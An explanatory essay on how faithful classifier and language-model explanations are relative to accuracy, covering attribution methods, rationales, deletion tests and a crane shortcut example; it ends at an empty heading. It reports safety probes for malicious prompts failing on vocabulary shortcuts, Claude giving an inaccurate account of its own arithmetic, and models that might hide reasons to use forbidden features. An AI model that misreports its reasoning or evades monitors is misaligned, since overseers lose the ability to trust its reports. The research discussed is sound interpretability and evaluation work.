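# Explanation fidelity and task accuracy in models that explain their own decisions

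## How a classifier can explain its decisions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier with two labels, and a system that sorts customer emails by department may have dozens. Developers usually build a classifier by training it. They collect inputs that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program to make its labels match the human ones as closely as possible. They then run the classifier on a test set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

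People who rely on a classifier often want a reason for a particular decision, either to catch errors or to decide how far to trust the classifier. Accuracy doesn't provide one because it describes a whole test set. Researchers have therefore found several ways to explain individual decisions, usually with highlighted words or a sentence or two of text. Explanations that look alike can come from very different processes. A researcher may run a calculation on the classifier from outside, or the model may produce the explanation itself.

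### From a spoken command to a label

Voice assistants depend on classifiers. *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020) describes the usual design, in which a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a language-understanding component interprets the text, and a dialogue manager picks the next action. The language-understanding component classifies the utterance by intent, which is the action the user requests, and fills the slots, which are the details needed for that action, such as a place or a time.

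The utterance "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" has the intent "meal" because the user is asking about meals. Boston and Denver fill the slots for the departure and arrival cities. Replacing Denver with Dallas would change a slot but not the intent. For this reason, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) argue in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* that city names do not explain an intent, even when the system needs them to carry out the request.

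The utterance comes from ATIS, a collection of air-travel enquiries that researchers have used since 1990. *A Survey on Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) reports that ATIS has 4,478 training utterances and 21 intents. It defines intent accuracy as the share of sentences with the right intent, and overall accuracy as the share with both the right intent and the right slots. A system with high intent accuracy can therefore still get a slot wrong, such as the destination city.

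By 2021 the best published intent accuracy on ATIS was above 99%, according to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021). Such figures need some care because the intents are very unevenly spread. *Incremental processing of noisy user utterances in the spoken language understanding task* (2019) puts "flight" at about 71% of the test utterances, so a program that always answered "flight" would score about the same. "Meal" makes up 0.13% of the training utterances, or about six of them. When Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya trained BERT, a language model from Google, on this data, it reached 97.2% accuracy but recognised only two of the six meal requests in the test set. The four misses lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also report that a model can label the Boston to Denver question "airline", a much more common intent in the training data.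 Either answer is therefore a realistic one to ask a model to explain.

### Attribution from outside the model

An attribution gives each input word a score that estimates how much the word contributed to the decision. Two methods of computing attributions are common in research on text classifiers.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method starts from a baseline that carries no information, which for text usually means setting all those numbers to zero, and moves in small steps to the real utterance. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output for "meal" changes as each number changes. The score for number *i* is (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, where F is the network's output, x the utterance,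 x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered so far. This is the average gradient along the path times the number's total change from the baseline. A word's score is the sum of its numbers' scores. The method averages along the path because the gradient at the utterance itself can be zero where the output has levelled off, even for a word that determined the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the utterance and the baseline. If the probability of "meal" were 0.02 at the baseline and 0.92 for the full utterance, the scores of the eleven words would add up to 0.90, though some could be negative. Using 20 to 300 steps usually gives a good approximation.

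LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only a classifier's outputs and is designed to work on any classifier. It makes many copies of the utterance with random words deleted, such as "What my meal options from Denver", and records the probability of "meal" that the classifier gives for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one weight for each word present. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights are the explanation, usually limited to a handful of words. If the probability falls sharply whenever "meal" is missing but hardly changes when "Boston" is, "meal" gets a large weight and "Boston" a weight near zero. An utterance of eleven words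 has only 2,048 such copies, but longer texts have far too many to try, so LIME samples them. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 5,000 for one explanation in a timing test. They also acknowledge that if the classifier's behaviour is far from additive even close to the original text, there may be no faithful formula of this kind.

With both methods, the classifier makes the decision and a separate calculation then produces the explanation, using the network's internals in integrated gradients and only its answers in LIME. An odd highlight may therefore reflect a fault in either the classifier or the explanation method. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier of questions, the method identified the word "charles" as a trigger for the label "yes/no question", which they took as a sign of an undesirable correlation in the model. They were probably right, but they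 also acknowledged that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they argued for integrated gradients from mathematical axioms instead.

Both methods date from when most text classifiers were small. Researchers have since adapted attribution to models that generate text, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

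### Selecting words first, then deciding

A developer can instead make the explanation part of how the model reaches its decision. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this with two modules. The first, the generator, goes through the whole text and marks each word to keep or drop. The kept words are the rationale, which is offered as the reason for the decision. The second module, the encoder, makes the prediction from the rationale alone.

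Lei and colleagues trained the two modules together on ordinary labelled data, without telling the generator which words make good reasons. The loss combined the prediction error, a penalty for each word selected, and a penalty for each switch between selecting and skipping. The last penalty favours phrases over scattered words. When the task was to predict a beer's appearance rating from a review, a typical rationale was a phrase about the beer's colour.

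For the Boston to Denver question, the generator might drop nine words and pass on only "meal options", which the encoder would then label "meal". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's main attraction as a guarantee that words outside the rationale cannot contribute to the prediction, because the encoder never receives them. Attribution provides no comparable guarantee.

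One process, the generator, selects words from the utterance as the explanation, or rationale, and a second process makes the decision from those words alone. The rationale is therefore guaranteed to contain everything the second process used. This guarantee doesn't cover the generator, which reads the whole utterance, including "airlines". The rationale doesn't show why the generator selected the words in it. When the two processes are trained together, the generator can also learn to select words that no person would accept as reasons.

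The same arrangement works with written reasons. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu et al. (2018) trained one network to write an explanation of how two sentences are related, and a separate network to choose the label from that explanation alone. A later variant also gives the second network the original input. This tends to help accuracy when the explanation leaves something out, but it also allows the network to choose the label from the input without using the explanation, as Kunz et al. (2022) point out in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*. For example, a network given both the explanation "the user is asking about food" and the full question could ignore the explanation and base the label on the word "airlines" in the question.

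### Writing a label and a reason together

Another family of models outputs both a label and a written reason. Camburu and colleagues built an early example for the same sentence-pair task. Their network turns the two sentences into a single list of numbers. A classifier uses the list to pick a label. A text generator takes the same list, with the chosen label as its first word, and writes the explanation.

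Given the airline question, such a model might output "meal" and then "the user wants to know what food the airlines offer". If the classifier had picked "airline", the generator would have started from that word and most likely produced a reason for it. The decision and the explanation share only their early processing, and the explanation depends on the label but not vice versa.

The classifier learns to match the correct labels, while the generator learns to match explanations written by crowd workers. Those workers saw the sentences and the correct label but had no information about the network. Training therefore rewards the generator for producing text that resembles a human reason, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

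Newer joint models use a single network, rather than separate parts, to write the label and the reason as one piece of text. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, caution against assuming that a single process produces both. A large network with spare capacity could learn to label well and to imitate human reasons well without using the same information for both. When they tested the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a text-generating model, they found its labels and reasons fairly closely associated. They regard this association as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually determined the decision.

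### Asking a language model afterwards

General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, can classify text without special training. A user can paste in the Boston to Denver question with a list of intents, ask for the right one, receive "meal", and then ask why. The reply will usually be fluent and sensible, for example that the question is about meal options and that the airlines and cities only narrow it down.

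The same network produced both answers, in separate runs. In the first run it generated a label from the utterance and the list. In the second it generated text from a longer input, which now contained the utterance, its own earlier label and the request for a reason. Nothing in this procedure obliges the second run to retrace what drove the first. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs, so that genuine introspection is unlikely. Theirs is an opinion paper, and there is experimental evidence that the two runs have something in common. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)) tested whether

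 explanations help a second model predict how the first will answer related questions. Its authors swapped each model's own explanation for one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. In all five model families they tested, the model's own explanations led to better predictions. An average advantage of this kind suggests that a model's explanations carry some information about its own decisions, though any single explanation may still be wrong.

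Users can also ask for an answer and an explanation in a single reply, as the prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does. The paper calls the result "post-hoc", although the attribution literature uses that term for outside methods such as LIME. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking for a reason in the same reply may change the decision. Another option is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, so that the reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer. However, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that explanations given before or after the answer can sound reasonable and be unfaithful.

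### Self-explanations and the evidence about them

A self-explanation is an explanation that the model itself produces, as highlighted words or text. Select-then-decide models, joint models and language models that answer a "why" question all produce self-explanations, but integrated gradients and LIME do not. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for text from large language models.

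An explanation's format doesn't show how it was produced. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether two database records described the same thing and, in the same reply, give each field or word a numerical importance score. These scores look just like LIME's output, but LIME derives its scores by querying the model many times, whereas these models generated theirs as text, with no instructions on how to arrive at them. When asked how they had assigned the scores, different models described different and largely inconsistent procedures.

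Much of the evidence on how accuracy relates to explanation comes from attribution methods. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that early tests of faithfulness used an external explanation algorithm, and Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya likewise obtained all their explanations from integrated gradients and LIME. Their BERT classifier outputs only an intent. A poor explanation score may mean that the classifier relied on the wrong words, or that the attribution method misidentified the words it relied on. It cannot mean that the classifier's own explanation was false, because the classifier doesn't produce one. Any result about accuracy and explanations must therefore be reported with the kind of explanation used.

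## Why an accurate model can give a false account of itself

Accuracy measures whether a model's decision matches the correct label. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Plausibility measures how well the explanation matches the reasons a person would give. These are separate measures, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility. They gave the example of a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on reasons the program never used, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought this could be the worst case of all.

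Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't test faithfulness by checking whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would catch more errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

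Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A short explanation leaves out most of the model's calculation, so it will nearly always misdescribe what the model did on some input. If one such input were enough to reject a method, every method would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed asking how faithful a method is on a particular task or group of inputs. Suppose a spam filter relies on the word "prize" in 90 emails and on the sender's address in another 10. An explanation that always cites "prize" is faithful for only the first 90.

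### A crane that stops on the wrong word

Suppose a crane has a classifier that labels each spoken command STOP or RAISE. The test set has 50 "halt" commands and 50 "raise" commands. Operators tend to add "now" when they want the crane to stop, so "now" occurs in 48 of the "halt" commands and 2 of the "raise" commands. The classifier has learned to output STOP when a command contains "now" and RAISE when it doesn't, regardless of the verb.

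| Command | With "now" | Without "now" |
|---|---|---|
| "Halt" (50) | 48 labelled STOP, correct | 2 labelled RAISE, wrong |
| "Raise" (50) | 2 labelled STOP, wrong | 48 labelled RAISE, correct |

The classifier's accuracy on the 100 commands is 96%. Suppose its explanation component always highlights the verb. A person asked for the deciding word would also always choose the verb, so the explanation is fully plausible. But it is wholly unfaithful, because swapping one verb for the other never changes the decision.

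Given the command "Raise the load now", the classifier outputs STOP and the component highlights "raise". A person would pick the same word, but it is an absurd reason for stopping, so an operator might become suspicious. The 96 correct decisions offer no such clue. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the command "Halt the load", without "now", makes the crane lift.

A tester could catch the false explanation by changing one word. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) proved a general version of this in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. If two inputs differ in a single word and get different decisions, an explanation that gives no weight to either word must have left out something that affected the decision. "Halt the load now" and "Halt the load please" are such a pair. Schneider and colleagues add that the available data may not contain a suitable pair, and that trying every possible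 input is usually impractical.

If the component instead highlighted "now" for each of the 50 STOP decisions, its explanations would be faithful but implausible. They would show exactly what determined the decisions, but no crane operator would accept "now" as a reason to stop. The RAISE decisions are harder to explain with highlights because their cause is a missing word, though a written explanation could mention the absence.

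An inaccurate model can have faithful explanations too. A classifier might output STOP whenever a command contains "load", a word that occurs in half of the "halt" commands and half of the "raise" commands. It would be right half the time, no better than chance, but highlighting "load" would still faithfully explain every STOP.

### The inference in four steps

The inference from high accuracy to a faithful explanation runs as follows:

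1. The model is nearly always right.
2. A model that is nearly always right relies on what makes the label correct.
3. The model's explanation names what makes the label correct.
4. So the explanation is faithful.

In the original crane example, the classifier is nearly always right, and the explanation correctly identifies the verb as what makes the label correct. But it would be false to conclude that the classifier relies on the verb, because it relies on "now". That word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but doesn't make it correct. The test set doesn't expose the shortcut because its commands come from operators with the same habit. At a site where operators said "now" equally often with both verbs, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%.

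### Shortcuts in detectors of malicious requests

A similar problem has occurred with probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a language model while it processes a prompt. Developers train probes to detect malicious requests. A high score doesn't prove that a probe has found the language model's representation of harmful intent, though researchers may be tempted to conclude that it has. The account being tested here is the researchers', since a probe doesn't explain itself, but it depends on the same assumption that an accurate classifier relies on what makes the label correct.

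Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models and found accuracies above 98% when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%. They then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. After a further rewrite that also changed the phrasing, the probes labelled at least 82% of the prompts correctly, so they had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. On an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests, one probe that had scored 99.4% labelled every request harmless.

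A 2026 study, *The Illusion of Intent*, removed the most telling words from the prompts, and the probes' AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so a perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Without the telling words, the probes ranked the benign prompt as more malicious in over nine pairs out of ten. This is strong evidence that the perfect scores depended on vocabulary, but weaker evidence about the language models themselves, which may represent intent in a way that the probes didn't need to use.

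There is some evidence that probes can pick up more than vocabulary, at least when vocabulary alone doesn't give away the labels in training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on harmful and benign prompts that both contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". On such prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text. On a second collection, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, but the appearance of harm still affected the probes, which flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts there that sounded harmful but were benign.

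### Redundant cues

The crane made four errors because of its shortcut, but a classifier can use a shortcut without making any. If "now" occurred in all 50 "halt" commands and in none of the "raise" commands, a classifier that relied on "now" would score 100%, and so would one that relied on the verb or on both. Accuracy on this test set would not show which of these a classifier relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This may be fair if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, but the assumption fails on a finite test set with redundant cues.

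Models can differ in this way even when their training data is identical. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a language model for each task and varied only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training texts. They kept copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly, chose texts to which all of these copies gave the same label, and computed an attribution score for every word. They then measured how well each copy's scores correlated with the average scores of the others.

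In their simplest task, each sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. All 100 copies they compared reached 100% accuracy, and their attributions agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the weight on the name. In a second version, the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so one class had no distinguishing word. Accuracy could still be perfect, but the average correlation between attributions for that class fell to about 0.7. The crane's RAISE decisions also depend on the absence of a word.

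Agreement also varied between two more realistic tasks. The models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy, and news articles from opinion pieces with around 96%. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts accounts for the difference in agreement. Their experiment shows that models with equal accuracy and identical labels can have different attributions. It doesn't prove that the copies had different reasons, because an attribution method can give weight to words that hardly matter, and they leave the connection with faithfulness open. The John and James result is the most favourable to the four-step inference, and it comes from a task with only one useful cue.

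### Right words, wrong route

A model can also use the right parts of the input and still give a false account of how it used them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its language model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

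The school method correctly justifies the answer 95, but the researchers found the model using a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. The company also acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The explanation would have been faithful if it had cited only the two numbers, but it also described a procedure, and that description could be false.

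Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can go wrong in a similar way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps, correct it without mentioning it, and give the right answer. A reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer.

### An explanation can be right by coincidence

Suppose the crane's developers retrain the classifier on better data, and it now relies on the verb. They don't change the explanation component, so it still highlights the verb. The premises and conclusion of the four-step inference are now all true.

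The explanation would have been the same if the retraining had failed. It is faithful only because the classifier now happens to rely on the word that the component always highlights. An operator can't use it to find out whether the classifier relies on the verb, which is the main thing an operator would want to know. The next round of training could make every explanation false again, and the highlights would stay the same.

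Real systems can have the same weakness, including joint models whose text generators learn to match human explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) sets a more useful standard for whether explanations convey what affected a prediction. Across many cases, they should mention a word more often when it matters than when it doesn't. The crane's component can't meet this standard because it mentions the verb whether or not the verb matters.

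### When the human route is also the most accurate

A defender of the inference could reply that the crane's test set was too easy. Suppose the developers add commands from a hundred other sites, where operators have different habits. "Now", politeness, sentence length and the first site's other quirks no longer predict anything. The meaning of the verb is the only cue that works at every site, so a classifier that scores 99% on the new test almost certainly relies on it. An explanation that names the verb is then right about both the task and the model.

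Siegel and colleagues hold a version of this view. They studied 75 language models on common-sense tasks and found that explanations became more faithful as accuracy rose. They think plausibility and faithfulness probably don't conflict for an accurate model on tasks of this kind. They don't extend the claim to cases where a model could benefit from hiding its reasons, such as when it needs features that the developers told it to ignore to get the best score.

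Convergence also has a mathematical argument behind it. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two successful networks should resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a result of this kind for two networks in which a linear conversion turns the activity of one into the activity of the other at two neighbouring layers. At the earlier layer, the share of the first network's units that match individual units in the second is at least m/d, where d is the number of units the first network has in that layer and m is the smallest number the task requires there. If the task requires 90 units, at least 90% must match when the first network has 100, but only 9% are guaranteed to match when it has 1,000.

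The theorem is therefore informative for networks with little spare capacity, and it is not clear that large language models fit that description. Extending it to people also requires assuming that the brain solves the same task with similarly little spare capacity. Even if a network closely matched a brain, the reasons people give might not match what either of them computes.

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend toward convergence largely disappeared in several measures of overall similarity when researchers corrected for the tendency of larger models to look similar by chance. More capable models still agreed increasingly on which items are close neighbours.

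Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared the parts of a picture that people considered most useful for recognising an object with the parts that influenced neural networks. Agreement improved with accuracy up to a point. The best-matching network accounted for about half of the variation in the human choices, and more accurate networks matched people less well. Some of these used background textures and watermarks. Many were as accurate as people, but they had found features that worked on the test and that people don't use.

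The convergence reply therefore holds only if the test includes many cases where each available shortcut gives the wrong answer. A test set from the same source as the training data won't provide them, however large it is. The human route must also be the most accurate one available to the model, which is easy to believe for a crane's verbs but much harder to believe for photographs or mental arithmetic.

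Where these conditions hold, the reply is a good defence of the premise that an accurate model relies on what makes the label correct. It doesn't show that the explanation is linked to the decision, so the explanation could still be right by coincidence. It also gives the least support when the decision is wrong, which is when an investigator is likely to need that support most.

### A close imitation can miss what makes a network accurate

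One way to avoid relying on a model's own account is to build a simple stand-in that imitates the model and take the explanation from that. LIME does this for inputs close to a given one. A stand-in can match the model's outputs closely, and so seem faithful, without capturing what makes the model good at its task.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested this on networks that predict a number rather than a label. Eshbaugh measured fit with R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a neural network reached an R² of 0.87, and a linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs instead. It matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted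 the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67.

Some of that shortfall may come from the fitting. In theory, the best linear imitation of an accurate network should predict the costs about as well as a linear formula fitted directly to them, but that would still leave the imitation near 0.78. The network outperformed a linear formula because of a small part of its behaviour that no linear formula could reproduce, so a linear imitation could match the network closely and still have none of that advantage.

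In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes. The linear stand-in matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10% of incomes, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both. But it predicted the real prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range and better at the top, a reversal that the degree of match did not reveal.

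## Testing highlighted words by deleting them

A rationale is the set of words that supposedly determined a model's decision, so a tester can check it by deleting words and running the model again. The tester first records the label the model chooses for the full text and the probability it gives that label. Next, the tester deletes the rationale and records the new probability of the same label. Finally, the tester runs the model on the rationale alone and records that label's probability again.

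DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built on earlier work to turn these three readings into two scores that have since become standard. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. If x is the text, r the rationale and m the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text, the scores are:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
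- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model relied on the rationale. A sufficiency score near zero means that the rationale is enough by itself, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

The crane classifier that outputs STOP whenever a command contains "now" makes a useful test case. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of STOP |
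|---|---|
| "Halt the load now" | 0.96 |
| "Halt the load" | 0.40 |
| "now" | 0.90 |
| "the load now" | 0.95 |
| "Halt" | 0.38 |

For the rationale "now", comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56 and sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. Deleting that one word switches the label to RAISE, while keeping only that word barely lowers the classifier's confidence. For the rationale "halt", comprehensiveness is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.58, so it fails both tests, even though any crane operator would prefer it as the explanation. The tester can find this out without knowing anything about the classifier's internals.

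### Reading the two scores

Attribution methods such as LIME score every word, so the tester must decide how many of the highest-scoring words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as people typically highlighted in that dataset or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A rationale that consists of the whole text has a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score too, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length.

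Choosing the same number of words at random gives a baseline. For a classifier of film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of 0.19 for LIME and 0.06 for random words. They also tested attention weights, the numbers that control how much a network draws on each word. In a task about pairs of sentences, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.49 for random words.

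Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, so the highlighted words were probably evidence against its decision. Negative sufficiency is less worrying. It means the model was more confident with the rationale alone, perhaps because the other words supported a different label. LIME's average sufficiency was −0.15 on yes/no questions about long Wikipedia passages.

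Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can also disagree. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which a person had highlighted only the first. The highlighted insult was sufficient, since the model was just as confident that the comment was an attack when it saw only those words. But it wasn't comprehensive, since deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001 because the second insult remained.

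Carton and colleagues' opposite case pairs a statement that a man is sitting on a couch with a claim that he is lying down. Deleting the human rationale removed nearly all the model's confidence, but so did deleting everything except the rationale. They suggest that the model had not learned how "sits" relates to "laying", so it couldn't reach its decision from the words a person would consider enough.

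### Faithful rationales for wrong decisions

Neither formula contains the correct label, so a wrong decision can have a perfectly faithful rationale. Given "Raise the load now", the crane classifier wrongly outputs STOP. Deleting "now" would again make the probability of STOP fall sharply, so "now" is as faithful a rationale for this error as for a correct decision. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report that models that accurately classify the ATIS enquiries and SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands, often get poor faithfulness scores. A weak model that repeats one label whatever the tester deletes will score near zero with any rationale.

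Some related tests do use the correct label. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) measures how much accuracy falls when the tester removes the supposedly important parts of an input. If the model was wrong to begin with, its accuracy on that input is already zero and can't fall. A rationale that correctly identifies the cause of the error therefore scores zero, or below zero if deleting it corrects the decision. Such a test can compare explanation methods across a dataset, but it is poorly suited to investigating a mistake.

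### What the model predicts from an empty input

Both scores depend on how confident the model was and on what it would predict from no text at all. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which the annotator highlighted nothing because it contained no attack. The model labels even an empty comment harmless, so keeping only this empty rationale lowered its confidence by just 0.03, which is an almost perfect sufficiency score.

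Their correction uses the null difference, which is m(x) minus the probability the model gives the same label when the input is empty. This estimates how much of the model's confidence comes from the text. They divide comprehensiveness by the null difference, and their corrected sufficiency is equivalent to 1 − sufficiency / null difference. Both corrected scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

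Suppose the crane classifier gives STOP a probability of 0.36 for an empty command. The null difference for "Halt the load now" is then 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60. The corrected comprehensiveness of "now" is 0.56 / 0.60 = 0.93, and its corrected sufficiency is 1 − 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.90, so the word accounts for nearly all of the command's effect on the decision.

Carton and colleagues applied the correction and found that rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty ones. In a fact-checking dataset, rationales had seemed much more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the correction removed most of this gap, which had come from the model's bias toward one label. The correction works less well when a decision rests on the absence of a word. The crane classifier, for example, also outputs RAISE for an empty command, so the correction divides by a null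 difference near zero.

### Cues that hide each other

Deletion can also miss a word that the model uses. A different crane classifier might output STOP when it finds either "halt" or "now". Deleting only one of them from "Halt the load now" would not change the output, so each word would appear unimportant when tested alone. Deleting both would reveal their importance. In the test's defense, a rationale with only one of the two words is incomplete, which low comprehensiveness is supposed to indicate.

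This reply doesn't help when a tester compares models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate the difficulty with two tiny models that each have four inputs, all switched on:

- 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

The "or" model and the "and" model both output 1 before any inputs are removed. The tester removes the inputs one at a time, in the order that lowers the output fastest, and averages the total fall after each step. In the "or" model, removing x₁ has no effect until x₂ is also removed, so the falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. In the "and" model, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.7 and removing x₃ lowers it to 0, so the falls are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.925. These are the best possible scores, so even a perfect explanation of the "or" model looks much worse than a perfect explanation of the "and"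 model.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly ideal for the first and poor for the second. They recommend rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text. Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Finding these limits is slow, taking about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

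Testers can also choose texts with no redundancy. The protocol in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes a sentiment word only from sentences that contain exactly one, because a second would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted.

### Broken text

"Halt the load" is still a normal command, but deleting "meal options" from the airline question leaves "What are my on airlines from Boston to Denver". A classifier trained on complete sentences has learned little about such strings, so its confidence may fall because the text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

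Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that deleting the words did cause that model's confidence to fall. They still think the scores mislead people, who expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on unfamiliar text, the model's behaviour depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started training with.

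Researchers have proposed preparing the model for the test by training it on every text twice, once in full and once with most of the words removed at random, with the same label both times. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When the researchers then deleted random words, the prepared models' accuracy fell by up to 22.9 points less than that of ordinary models.

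Comprehensiveness scores were considerably lower for prepared models. On the yes/no questions, the best rationales found by random search scored 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for prepared ones. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that broken text had strongly influenced the original scores. However, a prepared model is a different model and may reach its answers differently, so its scores are informative only if the developer uses that model.

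Erasing important words may produce few abnormal sentences for classifiers trained on a single task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) erased important words from film-review sentences and measured the probability the model assigned to the results. They counted a sentence as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. Across three attribution methods, erasure made at most 2.3% of sentences abnormal for a version of Google's Gemma model trained on the reviews, compared with 20% to 81% for a general-purpose version that follows instructions.

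Zheng and colleagues provide further evidence that deletion can work on text. They took explanations from established attribution methods, using integrated gradients for text, and added increasing amounts of random noise, so the noisier explanations should score worse. Plain deletion ranked the explanations almost exactly right on film reviews and yes/no questions, but nearly in reverse order on one set of images with GradCAM explanations. The text result weakens the objection, although a test can rank explanations correctly and still overestimate how faithful they all are.

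### Filling the gaps

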